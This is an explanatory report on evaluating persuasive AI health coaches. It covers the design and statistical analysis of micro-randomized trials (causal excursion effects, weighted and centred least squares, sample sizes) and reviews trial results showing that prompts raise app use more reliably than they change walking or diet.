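# Evaluating persuasive AI coaches for effectiveness, habituation and respect for autonomy

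## What persuasive AI coaches do and what needs testing

A persuasive AI coach is software that tries to change a person's daily behavior, for example by getting them to walk more, drink less or keep regular hours of sleep. It usually runs on a phone, often paired with a watch or wristband. It sends prompts, which are messages it initiates to influence what the user does next, and newer coaches also hold conversations. Its appeal is largely its lower cost. Jörke, Chung and colleagues point out in *Bloom* (2026) that one adult in four worldwide gets less physical activity than guidelines recommend, and that in-person coaching, one of the better remedies, is expensive to provide on that scale.

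Here, "persuasive" describes a coach's purpose and doesn't imply that its methods are bad. A coach can persuade a user by reminding her of a plan she made or by making her feel guilty. Evaluators need to test whether a given coach helps its users and whether its methods are fair.

### A walking coach's day

HeartSteps, a research app for inactive adults, is a good example because it is simple. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials*, describe a wristband that counts steps and an Android app that can suggest some movement at five times of day: the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. The team's earlier data had shown that people regularly have a chance to move at those times. Each of the five is a decision point, a moment when the system must choose whether to send a prompt.

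At lunchtime, a coaching app might decide whether to send an office worker an activity suggestion. It uses the step count from her wristband, the time, the day of the week, the weather and her phone's location. If she is driving, the app should send nothing, because a message could be dangerous. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a case where "do nothing" is the only acceptable option. Otherwise the app can suggest a walk of two to five minutes, or a minute or two of movement to break up the sitting, worded to fit her surroundings. At work, it might suggest a trip to the water cooler. She can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or snooze all suggestions for two, four, eight or twelve hours. Her step count over the next hour gives a first indication of whether she acted on the suggestion. In the evening, the app may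 ask her to plan the next day's activity.

Finally, a coach should adjust to how the user responds. If the after-dinner suggestion never leads to a walk, the coach should stop sending it. For the 2015 version, the researchers planned to make these adjustments themselves by studying six weeks of responses and writing better rules. Later systems adjust automatically while they run.

Researchers call this kind of system a just-in-time adaptive intervention. It uses a decision rule, a set of if-then statements, to choose whether to send support and what kind, based on the user's current situation. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025) uses the example of a programme for people giving up smoking. Every two hours while the person is awake, the system can offer an easy self-control technique, offer a more demanding one, or stay silent. It can use the person's own report of stress to help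 it choose. Its short-term goal (the proximal outcome) is for the person to have used such techniques in the past hour. Its long-term goal (the distal outcome) is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12.

Some of these systems make decisions far more often than HeartSteps. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, counted 11 studies in which the system could act every minute and 11 in which it could act once to several times a day. Only one study explicitly told users in the prompts why they were getting them.

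HeartSteps' suggestions are a push component, meaning that the system starts the exchange. A pull component waits for the user, as when a smoker with a craving opens an app to look for coping strategies. It doesn't interrupt the user, but it works only if the person notices the need and remembers that help is available. Push removes that condition by interrupting people. Qian and colleagues say that people can become irritated and abandon the app, or grow so used to notifications that they stop noticing them. They advise pushing only the minimum that achieves the effect.

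Companies often call a pushed message a nudge. In behavioural economics, a nudge is any change in how a choice is presented that steers people while leaving every option open, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. In mobile health, Jörke and colleagues note, it often means a push notification sent at a well-chosen moment. The two senses don't always coincide, since a notification can leave every option open and still be poorly timed, for example if it is the ninth that day.

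### Message libraries, bandits and language models

The oldest coaches choose from a fixed library of messages, using rules that designers write in advance. For example, a coach might send message 14 whenever a user has sat still for an hour on a weekday. Such a coach is rigid but easy to audit, since one person can read everything it will ever send. Jörke and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which coaching chatbots from before the era of language models got people to move more.

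The next generation uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from results which option works best in each situation. At each decision point, it estimates which option will do best. It usually picks that option but sometimes tries another to keep learning, then updates its estimates based on what the user did. The options can be as simple as sending a message or staying silent, but they can also be styles of persuasion. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (2025) illustrates a system in which a bandit selects the persuasive strategy.

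Much then depends on what the designers count as a good result. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that in this field it is often a short-term proxy for health, and that maximizing the proxy won't necessarily bring lasting benefit. A bandit rewarded for opened notifications, for example, will learn to get notifications opened, whether or not that improves the user's health.

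Third-generation coaches use a language model to write and converse. One example is Beebo, the coach in Bloom, a research app from Stanford. Beebo starts with a long conversation about the user's goals, past attempts and obstacles, then agrees on a weekly plan with her and checks in each week to revise it. It can query the data from her watch, and it keeps a summary of every earlier conversation. For each reply, the model first selects a strategy from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws reasons for change out of the client instead of prescribing them, and then writes a message that applies that strategy. Filters check the reply for five kinds of harm, including endorsing guilt-based motivation, and the system rewrites any reply that fails.

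A language model can use facts that step counters don't record, such as a change of shift or a dislike of gyms, but nobody can review all its messages in advance.

Real systems combine methods from different generations. Bloom uses a language model to write its notifications but sends them on a fixed schedule, the oldest kind of timing: every morning, every evening and 15 minutes after each planned activity.

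### What is on the market in late 2026

Google's Health Coach, which runs on the company's Gemini models, is a clear example of a persuasive AI coach. In May, Google (2026) announced its general release at $9.99 a month or $99 a year. The coach draws on sleep and fitness data, nutrition, menstrual cycles, location, weather and, if the user shares them, medical records. It sends users what Google calls "timely insights and nudges", and answers questions when they press an "Ask Coach" button. If a user asks whether she sleeps better after exercise, the model has to reason numerically over her sleep records, as Google Research explains in *How we are building the personal health coach*. Google says more than 500,000 people gave feedback during the preview.

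The company grades the coach's advice on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization, but the launch announcement gives no figures on whether people sleep better or walk more because of it.

General-purpose agents have begun to offer similar help. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as assistants inside ChatGPT that look for ways to help "before you ask". They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta launched its rival, Muse, for adults in the United States in September. Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) lists a yearlong exercise plan among its uses. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises unprompted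 suggestions and a training plan that adapts to changes in the rest of the user's life.

Neither company presents its agent mainly as a health coach. But an agent that knows a user's fitness goal, can see her schedule and may write to her first has most of what HeartSteps had, and it can also take action, such as booking a class instead of suggesting one. Meta stresses that users stay in control. They choose which apps Muse can reach, and it asks before it sends an email or buys anything. Those controls limit what the agent does on the user's behalf, which is a separate issue from how often, and by what means, it may press the user herself.

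### Three questions that can have different answers

Anyone deciding whether to use, sell or regulate a persuasive AI coach needs to know whether people do more of the target behaviour than they would have done without it, whether it keeps working after the novelty has gone, and whether it respects the user's right to decide, including the right to ignore the coach.

Companies can easily measure engagement, meaning opens, minutes and replies in the app, because server logs already record it, but it can be a poor proxy for behaviour. In a four-week field study of Bloom, Jörke and colleagues gave 26 people the full app and 28 people a version without the language model. That version kept the weekly plans, the notification schedule and a garden on the phone screen that grows as the user completes activities. The group with the language model spent more than five times as long in the app, but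 data from participants' watches showed no clear advantage in physical activity. Both groups moved more than they had before the study, and the number of people reaching the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled.

The study was too small to rule out a modest difference in exercise, and the researchers estimated that detecting one would have taken hundreds of participants. It also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind what OpenAI sells now, so a current coach might do better. Still, engagement differed fivefold with no visible difference in exercise, which should worry anyone who reports engagement as success.

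Bloom users who had the language model did report enjoying exercise more and being easier on themselves when they missed a goal. Suppose another coach lacks these benefits and sends eight reminders a day, each warning that a streak is about to end. The user opens the app every time to clear the warning, so engagement rises, but she walks no more than before. By the third week she feels harried, and she leaves notifications on only because the setting to turn them off is four menus deep. This coach would score well on measures of app use, even though it has not changed her behaviour and has treated her badly. A coach could also change behaviour while treating people badly, for example by shaming them into higher step counts for years.

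A coach that works in its first week may have stopped working by its tenth, and the data can hide the change. Zhao warns that a missing response may mean that the person has disengaged, so an analyst who records it as a neutral result will misinterpret it.

### Why comparing coach with no coach is not enough

The usual test of a health programme is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign half the volunteers to the coach and half to no coach, then compare the groups' averages at the end. This design is well suited to finding out whether the whole package helps but, as Klasnja and colleagues explain, poorly suited to finding out which part helped, or when.

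For example, a trial might find that after twelve weeks the coached group walks 600 more steps a day than the comparison group. Each of five daily prompts might add 120 steps. Or the lunchtime prompt might add 700, the after-dinner prompt might reduce the total by 100 because people resent it, and the other three might do nothing. Or the prompts might have no effect, and people might walk more because they now wear a step counter. The trial result would be the same in all three cases, but the designer should keep all five prompts in the first, drop four in the second, and provide only the step counter in the third.

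Researchers can't reliably measure the effect of prompts by comparing moments when the coached group received one with moments when it didn't, because the coach picked those moments. If its rule favours dry days and free half-hours, users were likelier to walk at those times anyway, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that walking to the prompts. Random assignment at the start balanced the two groups of people but not the moments within each person's day. It does allow researchers to compare results by traits that people had before the trial, such as age.

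Respect for autonomy is hard to evaluate for the same reason. An exit survey may show that people felt pestered but not which of several hundred messages made them feel that way.

Researchers can learn more from a factorial experiment, in which different volunteers receive different combinations of components. It could show that evening planning helps and activity suggestions do not. But it would not show when a suggestion helps, which is most of what a designer needs to know for a system built around timing. Klasnja and colleagues therefore randomized whether to send a suggestion at each of five times a day for 42 days, which gave them 210 small experiments on every participant.

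## How a micro-randomized trial measures the effect of a single prompt

A micro-randomized trial is a series of small experiments that all follow the same steps. At each decision point, the app checks whether the user is available. If she is, a random draw decides whether she gets a prompt, and a sensor or a short survey records what she does next. The cycle repeats a few hours later. The design dates from 2015, and by late 2025 *Missing data in microrandomized trials* had counted more than 80 published studies that discuss or use it.

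### One decision point from start to finish

The designers first choose the decision points. The team behind HeartSteps, the first well-known trial of this kind, originally wanted one every waking minute but settled on five a day, at times each participant chose. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical app for people recovering from alcohol dependence that checks every two minutes whether the user is close to a liquor store. In LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, a decision point occurs whenever a participant's phone registers her arrival at a grocery store or restaurant (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*). If nobody knows which moments are promising, Qian and colleagues suggest using a great many decision points with a low chance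 of a prompt at each, then using the data to decide which ones to keep.

HeartSteps checked whether a participant was available before making a draw. Besides drivers and people who had snoozed their suggestions, it treated anyone who was already walking or had stopped within the past 90 seconds as unavailable, and made no draw for them. The check has to come before the draw because otherwise the prompt itself could affect which moments count. Since the trial produces no evidence about prompts at unavailable moments, a coach built on its results must not send prompts at those moments either.

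If the user is available, the app randomly decides whether to send a prompt and records the probability it used along with the result. HeartSteps, for example, sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to break up sitting with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. The team wanted people to see about two suggestions a day, but in pilot testing people missed roughly one a day because their phones were in bags and coat pockets, so the team raised the average sent to three. BariFit, a trial for people who had undergone weight-loss surgery, used a total probability of 0.3 at each of five daily decision points because its designers thought participants would tolerate about 1.5 suggestions a day.

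Then the app measures the proximal outcome over a fixed window. For activity suggestions in HeartSteps, this was the step count over the next 30 minutes. Five or even 15 minutes might have been too short for someone to finish a task and get up. Over an hour, the effect of a two-minute stretch would have been undetectable amid people's other walking. For the evening planning prompt, the sensible window was the whole next day. A badly chosen window can make a useful prompt look ineffective, and Qian and colleagues say that behavioural theory offers little help in choosing one. They recommend measuring as finely as participants can tolerate, because data such as minute-by-minute step counts let analysts try other windows afterwards.

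Most of the data in a micro-randomized trial comes from randomizing each participant many times. HeartSteps had only 37 participants, but *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports 7,770 possible decision points for activity suggestions. Over that many randomizations at a constant probability, the moments with a prompt come to resemble the moments without one in weather, workload and mood, including things that no sensor records. Any difference in steps beyond chance is therefore due to the prompts.

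### The causal excursion effect

A user at lunchtime on day 12 would walk some number of steps if she got a prompt and some number if she didn't. Only one of these can happen, so nobody can observe the effect of that prompt on her. Researchers instead estimate the average effect over many people and moments.

Her history complicates the average. What she does on day 12 may depend on every prompt she has had since day 1. With 210 draws per person there are about 10⁶³ possible sequences of prompts and silences, so a trial can't realistically compare one complete sequence with another. Statisticians instead take the past as the trial's draws happened to produce it, and compare two ways of departing from it at a single decision point. That departure is the "excursion". In symbols, the causal excursion effect is

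β(t, s) = E[ Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ]

Here Yₜ is the proximal outcome after decision point t, and Āₜ₋₁ is everything the app assigned before t. The 1 and the 0 stand for sending and withholding a prompt at t. E is the average over moments that meet the conditions after the bar. Iₜ = 1 means the user is available, and Sₜ = s means the user is in a situation of interest, such as being at work. Without Sₜ, the formula gives the average effect over all situations.

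For a yes-or-no outcome, such as opening an app, researchers usually compare the rates with and without a prompt as a ratio. If 12% of users open the app after a prompt and 8% open it without one, the ratio is 1.5, and the effect is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.41.

A micro-randomized trial estimates a prompt's effect only at moments when people are available to receive one, and Liao and colleagues point out that the available group changes as the trial goes on. Some people form a walking habit and are already walking when the suggestion would come, while others get fed up and keep switching suggestions off. The average excludes both groups at those moments, so the estimated effect can rise or fall over the weeks even if nobody's response to a prompt has changed.

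Because the estimated effect is averaged over past prompts, it measures only what one more or one fewer prompt would do to a user who otherwise followed the trial's schedule. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, stress that it does not compare prompting at every decision point with never prompting. Still, it is close to what a designer needs to know when deciding whether to adjust a rule. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) argues that a trial needs fewer participants to detect this average than to detect effects specific to each full history.

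### Why a raw comparison misleads

Comparing average steps after a prompt with average steps after no prompt is enough to estimate the prompt's effect when the probability of sending one is constant. It isn't enough when that probability depends on the user's circumstances, and a hypothetical example shows how large the error can be.

The coach's users are busy half the time and free half the time. Without a prompt they take 100 steps when busy and 300 when free. A prompt adds 20 steps when they are busy and 60 when they are free, so its true average effect is 40. The coach favours free moments and prompts with probability 0.8 then, but only 0.2 when users are busy. Over 1,000 decision points the data would look like this:

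| | Busy (500 moments) | Free (500 moments) |
|---|---|---|
| With a prompt | 100 moments, averaging 120 steps | 400 moments, averaging 360 steps |
| Without a prompt | 400 moments, averaging 100 steps | 100 moments, averaging 300 steps |

The prompted moments average (100 × 120 + 400 × 360) / 500 = 312 steps. The unprompted ones average (400 × 100 + 100 × 300) / 500 = 140. The difference is 172 steps, more than four times the true effect. Most of it arises because people walk more when they are free, and the coach sent most of its prompts then.

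Weighting each moment by one divided by the probability of the choice made there, to prompt or not, corrects this. A prompt at a busy moment had a probability of 0.2, so it counts five times. A prompt at a free moment had a probability of 0.8, so it counts 1.25 times. The 100 busy prompted moments then have a total weight of 500, as do the 400 free ones, which gives an average of (120 + 360) / 2 = 240. The same calculation for the unprompted moments gives (100 + 300) / 2 = 200. The difference is 40, the true average effect. This method requires the app to have recorded its probabilities, because an analyst with only the messages and step counts would have to guess how the coach chose its moments.

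Adding "busy or free" to an ordinary regression is not a reliable substitute for the weights. Such a regression gives each kind of moment an influence proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a prompt. It also gives 40 in this example, but only because 0.2 × 0.8 happens to equal 0.8 × 0.2. If the coach prompted busy users with probability 0.5 instead, the weighted answer would still be 40, but the regression would give about 36 because busy moments, where prompts do less, would have more influence.

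### Weighted and centred least squares

Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, built this weighting into a regression that can also use other information about the user. The method chooses the values of α and β that make the following sum, over all participants and decision points, as small as possible:

Σ Iₜ Wₜ [ Yₜ − g(Hₜ)·α − (Aₜ − p̃ₜ) Sₜ·β ]²

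The expression in square brackets is a prediction error, the steps the user took (Yₜ) minus the steps the model predicts. The availability indicator Iₜ is 0 when the user was unavailable, which removes those moments from the sum.

The term g(Hₜ)·α roughly predicts the outcome from the user's history, Hₜ, using, for example, her step count in the half hour before the decision point. It accounts for variation unrelated to the prompt. A better prediction makes the estimate of β more precise, but even a poor one doesn't bias it in a large sample. This matters because by the last week of a trial the history contains hundreds of variables, and nobody knows the right formula for combining them.

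The centred term, Aₜ − p̃ₜ, makes this tolerance possible. Aₜ is 1 for a prompt and 0 for silence, and p̃ₜ is a reference probability that the analyst picks. With a reference of 0.5, a prompt enters as +0.5 and a silence as −0.5. After weighting, this term averages zero whatever the user's history, so errors in the rough prediction don't bias the estimated effect.

The weight Wₜ is the reference probability of what happened divided by the app's probability of it. In the example above, with a reference of 0.5, events with probability 0.2 get a weight of 2.5 and events with probability 0.8 get 0.625. These weights are in the same ratio as 5 and 1.25, so the answer is again 40. If the app's probability never changes, the analyst can set the reference equal to it, which makes every weight 1 and reduces the method to an ordinary unweighted regression.

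Finally, Sₜ·β is the effect of the prompt, which the trial is designed to estimate. For an overall average, Sₜ is 1 and β is a single number. If Sₜ also records whether the moment was free, β has two parts, the effect at a busy moment (20 steps) and the additional effect at a free one (40 steps).

Boruvka and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 30 people and 30 decision points each, in which the true average effect was −0.20. When the analysis left out a variable that strongly influenced the prompt's effect, two standard regression methods gave an average estimate of −0.10, half the true size. Their 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true effect in 95% of trials, but did so in only 78% and 57%. The weighted and centred method gave an average estimate of −0.20, and its intervals contained the true effect in 95% of trials.

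The method can still give a biased estimate if analysts misuse it. The reference probability may depend only on variables in Sₜ. When the researchers deliberately broke this rule, the estimate shifted to −0.14. Modelling the correlation between one person's successive outcomes inside the regression, as analysts habitually do, can also bias the estimate. They should instead treat the outcomes as independent when estimating β and account for the correlation in the standard errors. Trials with 50 people or fewer also need a small-sample correction.

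### Moderators and the trial's own prompting rate

A moderator is a variable associated with a larger or smaller effect of the prompt. The usual candidates are time in the study, location and recent dose (how many prompts the user has had lately). The analyst measures the candidate before the random draw and includes it in Sₜ. For time, the simplest model of the effect is β₀ + β₁ × day. If the first day counts as 0, β₀ is the effect on that day and β₁ is the change in the effect with each further day.

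Estimates of how moderators such as location change a prompt's effect are much less certain than estimates of the average effect. Qian, Xiang and Cheng (2026), in *Primary and Secondary Analysis for Micro-Randomized Trial (MRT)*, analyze a synthetic data set modeled on HeartSteps. The overall effect is 0.157 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17% more steps, with a 95% interval from 0.031 to 0.284. The effect is 0.244 at home or at work and 0.109 elsewhere, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.44. Since that interval includes zero, the data don't establish whether location matters and are a weak reason to stop prompting people who are out. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that location caused it, because the app randomizes prompts, not locations, and people at home may, for example, have more time.

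Recent dose deserves special attention because it depends on the trial's design. For simplicity, suppose a prompt adds 50 steps if there was no prompt at the previous decision point and 10 if there was. In a trial that sends prompts with probability 0.2, the average effect will be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 steps. With probability 0.8, the same messages will have an average effect of 18 steps. Both results are correct, but a company that relies on the 42-step result and starts prompting at every decision point will get only 10 steps from almost every message.

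Qian and colleagues make the same point by comparing one prompt every other day with four a day. At four a day, people may tune out until the effect is close to zero. They therefore want a trial to burden people about as much as the finished product will. Boruvka and colleagues advise researchers always to report the prompting probabilities next to the effect. Effects on end-of-study outcomes also depend on those probabilities, according to *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025). Splitting the results by recent dose helps, and in the invented case it would recover the 50 and the 10 in both trials. But real fatigue probably builds up over weeks, so looking only at the last prompt or two will capture just part of it.

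### How many participants a trial needs

Liao and colleagues calculated sample sizes for a 42-day trial with five decision points a day and a 0.4 probability of a prompt at each. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect that starts at zero and peaks around day 29. They measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, and behavioural scientists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. To detect an average effect of 0.10, the trial needs 32 people if they are available 70% of the time and 52 if they are available 40% of the time. To detect an effect of 0.05, it needs 112 and 193 people respectively.

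The researchers remark that these samples seem unbelievably small. The samples are large enough because each participant serves partly as her own comparison, and because the calculation assumes that the effect changes smoothly from day to day, so all 210 decision points help to estimate one curve. Estimating the effect at the first decision point alone would require far more people, about as many as in a conventional trial.

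In the formula, precision grows with the number of people, the number of available decision points and p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.24 when p is 0.4, but only 0.09 when p is 0.1. Cutting the prompt probability from 0.4 to 0.1 therefore requires about 2.7 times as many available decision points to measure the same effect with the same precision. Less frequent prompts may each have a larger effect, which would offset some of that increase.

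A trial will be too small if its planners overestimate the effect or people's availability, or if the outcome varies more after prompts than after silences. Adjusting for good predictors of the outcome can increase power. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) suggests that a smoking study could adjust for how much of the previous hour a participant had spent stressed. All these figures concern the average effect of prompting compared with silence. Comparing two wordings is harder, because each is used in only some of the prompts and the difference between their effects is likely to be small. Lin and Qian provide a separate formula for this comparison.

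### What can break the design

Carry-over, the lingering influence of earlier prompts, doesn't bias the estimated effect of a later prompt, because each draw is random given everything that has gone before. It can make the estimate incomplete, however. If a user takes a walk after a lunchtime prompt and then skips the one she would have taken at four o'clock, her activity rises in the 30-minute window but not over the whole day. For such cases, Boruvka and colleagues define lagged effects, which compare outcomes several decision points later. When the outcome window extends past the next decision point, Lin and Qian compare sending one prompt and no more within the window with sending none at all. This comparison uses only the cases where no later prompt was sent, so at a prompt probability of 0.6, each extra decision point in the window leaves 40% of the available cases.

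Missing data are a more serious problem, because people often stop responding for reasons related to the prompts or their behaviour, and this biases the estimate. Data lost for unrelated reasons, such as a flat wristband battery, only make it less precise. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives the example of stressed participants who neither follow a suggestion nor answer the survey about it, which makes the suggestion look more effective than it is. As an invented example, suppose 40% of people do a breathing exercise after a prompt and 30% do one without it, a true effect of ten percentage points. If those who ignored the prompt answer the follow-up survey only half as often as everyone else, 57% of the answers after a prompt will report an exercise, and the apparent effect will be 27 points. Most analyses nonetheless drop the incomplete records.

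Interference, where one user's prompts change another user's behaviour, is likely in any app with step contests, shared goals or group chats. If Ana's prompt also gets Ben out walking, Ben's unprompted moments no longer show what happens without prompts. The standard definition of the effect assumes this doesn't happen, so an app with social features needs a different definition. Groups cause a statistical problem even without interference, because members of the same clinic or team may respond to prompts similarly. In one scenario simulated in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in the Presence of Cluster-Level Treatment Effect* (2021), the usual method estimated the effect correctly on average, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 56% to 72% of the time.

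The last threat comes from coaches that learn. If a contextual bandit settles on a fixed policy, it may always prompt in some situations and never in others, and neither kind of situation then allows a comparison between prompting and staying silent. When the probability of a prompt is 1, there are no silent moments to weight, and when it is 0, the weight would be one divided by zero. Probabilities near these extremes also cause problems. A prompt sent with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100, so a handful of such moments can decide the result.

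The usual fix is to clip the probabilities. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes a method in which the research team chooses a floor above 0 and a ceiling below 1, such as 0.1 and 0.9, and the algorithm moves any probability outside that range to the nearer limit. The choice of algorithm also matters, because some bandits pick the option with the best score, which leaves nothing random to analyse. Gonzalez and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option from its current estimates and picks the highest, so its choices remain partly random.

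Clipping makes the coach benefit users less, since it will sometimes choose the option it estimates to be worse. The loss may be small. In tests based on HeartSteps, the methods in *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) preserved a trial's statistical power and still raised activity considerably. When an algorithm learns from all users' pooled data, one person's response also changes how likely others are to be prompted later. Ordinary standard errors assume independent participants, so such trials need special methods like those in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022), which treats excursion effects as a main application.

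### How it compares with other trials

Everyone in a micro-randomized trial has the coach, so the trial estimates what prompts add for people who already have the app, the wristband and the rest of the package. It can't replace an ordinary parallel-group trial, which compares people who have the coach with people who don't.

Whether to randomize people once or at each decision point depends on whether the question is about a policy or a single message. BariFit did both in one trial. To learn whether people walk more over four months if they get an occasional day off from step goals, the team assigned each person to one version at the start and kept them on it. The team randomized activity suggestions at each decision point because it wanted to study individual messages. LowSalt4Life 2 also splits its participants at the start, between the app alone and the app with prompts. After two months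 it splits the prompted group again, between the original rule and one that learns.

*Personalizing digital mental health* describes micro-randomized trials as essentially factorial experiments carried out in sequence. In its 60-day study, each participant was randomly assigned every day to one of seven options (six types of text message or no message) and one of three times of day. Because each person receives many of the 21 combinations instead of staying in one, the trial needs fewer participants, but yesterday's combination may affect today's response.

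A commercial A/B test is usually a large parallel-group trial. The company assigns each account to version A or version B and compares a figure such as purchases or opened notifications. Large samples can reveal small differences, but the test still gives only one average per version and doesn't estimate when a message helps. *Beyond A/B Testing* (2018) argued for sequential randomization in online education, and researchers have since applied the design to AI products, as in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026). A company that already randomizes individual notifications has most of what it needs for a micro-randomized trial. It would also have to record availability, the probability of each draw and what the user did next, including at the decision points where it sent nothing, because those are the comparison for the messages it sent.

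## What prompts change within hours: app use and health behaviour

Prompts reliably get people to open an app, but it is much less clear whether they get people to walk more or eat differently over the next few hours. HeartSteps and VALENTINE, a trial in heart patients, recorded extra steps after prompts early on, but three trials published in 2026 found no average effect on health behaviour.

### myBPmyLife: more app use, no more steps

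The most informative of these trials is myBPmyLife, a six-month test of an app for people with high blood pressure in Michigan. Golbus (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, analysed 287 participants and 187,517 decision points. Four times a day, the app randomly sent an activity prompt (12.5% chance), a diet prompt (12.5%) or nothing (75%), so people got about one prompt a day. The app tailored activity prompts to the weather, the time and the person's mobility, and diet prompts to their grocery day and their confidence in choosing food with less salt. Some prompts addressed the person by name.

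This tailoring did not detectably change behaviour. In the hour after an activity prompt, people took 1.01 times as many steps as in the hour after no prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.04. The average hour contained 456 steps, so the interval runs from roughly 9 fewer steps to 18 more, though this conversion is rough because the analysis compared logarithms of step counts. A two-minute walk is about 200 steps. Unless some prompts made people walk less, at most about one prompt in ten can have led to a two-minute walk that wouldn't have happened anyway.

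The diet prompts also had no clear effect on logged food choices. Over the 24 hours after a prompt, people logged 0.93 times as many lower-sodium choices as they otherwise did, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.04. But within an hour of a prompt, they were nearly twice as likely to use the app (a ratio of 1.96) and made 2.13 times as many searches for low-sodium food. The team added these measures of app use after the fact, which is normally a reason for caution, but the intervals start at 1.81 and 1.73, too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

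The prompts reached people, and many looked up alternatives to salty food as prompted. But there is no evidence that they then chose those alternatives more often.

### Why the package could work when its prompts didn't

Prompts were only one part of what these participants received. *Physical activity and diet just-in-time adaptive intervention to reduce blood pressure* (Dorsch, Golbus and colleagues, 2025) reports the parent trial, which enrolled 602 people. All of them got a blood pressure monitor and a smartwatch, and half also got the app, with its goals, feedback and prompts. Golbus reports that at six months the app group walked 489 more steps a day than the comparison group (95% interval 22 to 956) and ate 285 mg less sodium (108 to 462), about 9% of what they ate at the start. But the package did not lower systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) any more than self-monitoring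 did.

The prompts' effect within the hour can't account for the 489 steps. People got an activity prompt about every other day, so even at the top of the interval, 18 extra steps per prompt, the prompts would add only about 9 steps a day. If the activity prompts produced the whole gain directly, each one would have had to add about 1,000 steps, nearly all of them more than an hour later.

Golbus suggests that the benefit may have come from the app itself, through goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback, and that the content of the prompts mattered little. If so, prompts are useful because they bring people back to the app. Golbus cites earlier studies in which people who used health apps more also had better results, but this is weak support because a motivated person will both open the app and go for walks. In the Bloom study, much heavier app use came with no visible gain in exercise,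 which is another reason to doubt this explanation.

Alternatively, the prompts may have changed behaviour in ways that the short-term measures missed. Someone who reads a suggestion at lunch may not walk until after dinner, and someone else may buy the low-salt soup but never log it. The prompts may also have gradually taught people which foods are salty, or reminded them of their step goals, without any single prompt having a visible effect.

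Researchers could tell these explanations apart, and the easiest test would use data that the watches already collected. If people respond later in the day, their step counts over 24 hours should be higher after an activity prompt than after none. Golbus recommends that future trials measure this, along with food choices over 48 hours. However, a day's steps vary far more than an hour's, so the test would detect only a fairly large delayed effect. To test whether people eat soup without logging it, researchers would need to measure salt intake outside the app, both after prompts and when no prompt was sent.

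Neither test would detect gradual learning, because a person who learned something from last month's prompts still knows it on days without one. To detect it, researchers have to give some people the app with prompts and others the app alone for months, as LowSalt4Life 2 does. If both groups end up eating and walking alike, the prompts add nothing to the app. If the prompted group does better, either the advice or the extra visits to the app could be the reason. Researchers could test this by randomizing whether a prompt gives a complete tip on the lock screen or only invites the user to open the app.

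### How many extra app visits a prompt produces

Two earlier trials made app use their main outcome. Bell, Garnett and colleagues, in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (2023), studied Drink Less, a free British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At 8 p.m. every day for 30 days, the app randomly assigned each of 349 new users to receive a standard reminder to fill in the drinks diary (probability 0.3), one of 30 newly written messages (0.3), or nothing (0.4).

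*To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) reports an 89-day trial with 1,255 users of JOOL, a commercial wellbeing app that employers offer to office workers. At most once a day, the app either sent a user a health tip or withheld it, with equal probability. The outcome was whether the user rated their sleep, energy, eating and so on in the app within 24 hours. The app requires these ratings from anyone who opens it, so this is close to a measure of opening the app.

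| App | Source | What counted as use | Window | Ratio, prompt to no prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink Less | Bell and colleagues | Opening the app | 1 hour | 3.52 (2.92 to 4.25) |
| myBPmyLife | Golbus | Using the app | 1 hour | 1.96 (1.81 to 2.10) |
| Drink Less | Bell and colleagues | Opening the app | 24 hours | 1.26 (1.19 to 1.34) |
| JOOL | Bidargaddi and colleagues | Completing the ratings | 24 hours | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |

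The measured effect of a prompt depends greatly on how long afterwards app use is counted. Between 8 and 9 p.m., 3.6% of Drink Less users opened the app on evenings without a prompt and about 13% did on evenings with one, a gain of nine percentage points. Over the full 24 hours, 28% opened it without a prompt and about 35% with one, a gain of just under seven points. So roughly a quarter of the extra openings in the first hour came from people who would have opened the app later anyway. A company that advertised only the 3.5-fold increase in the first hour would be accurate but would exaggerate the effect of its prompts.

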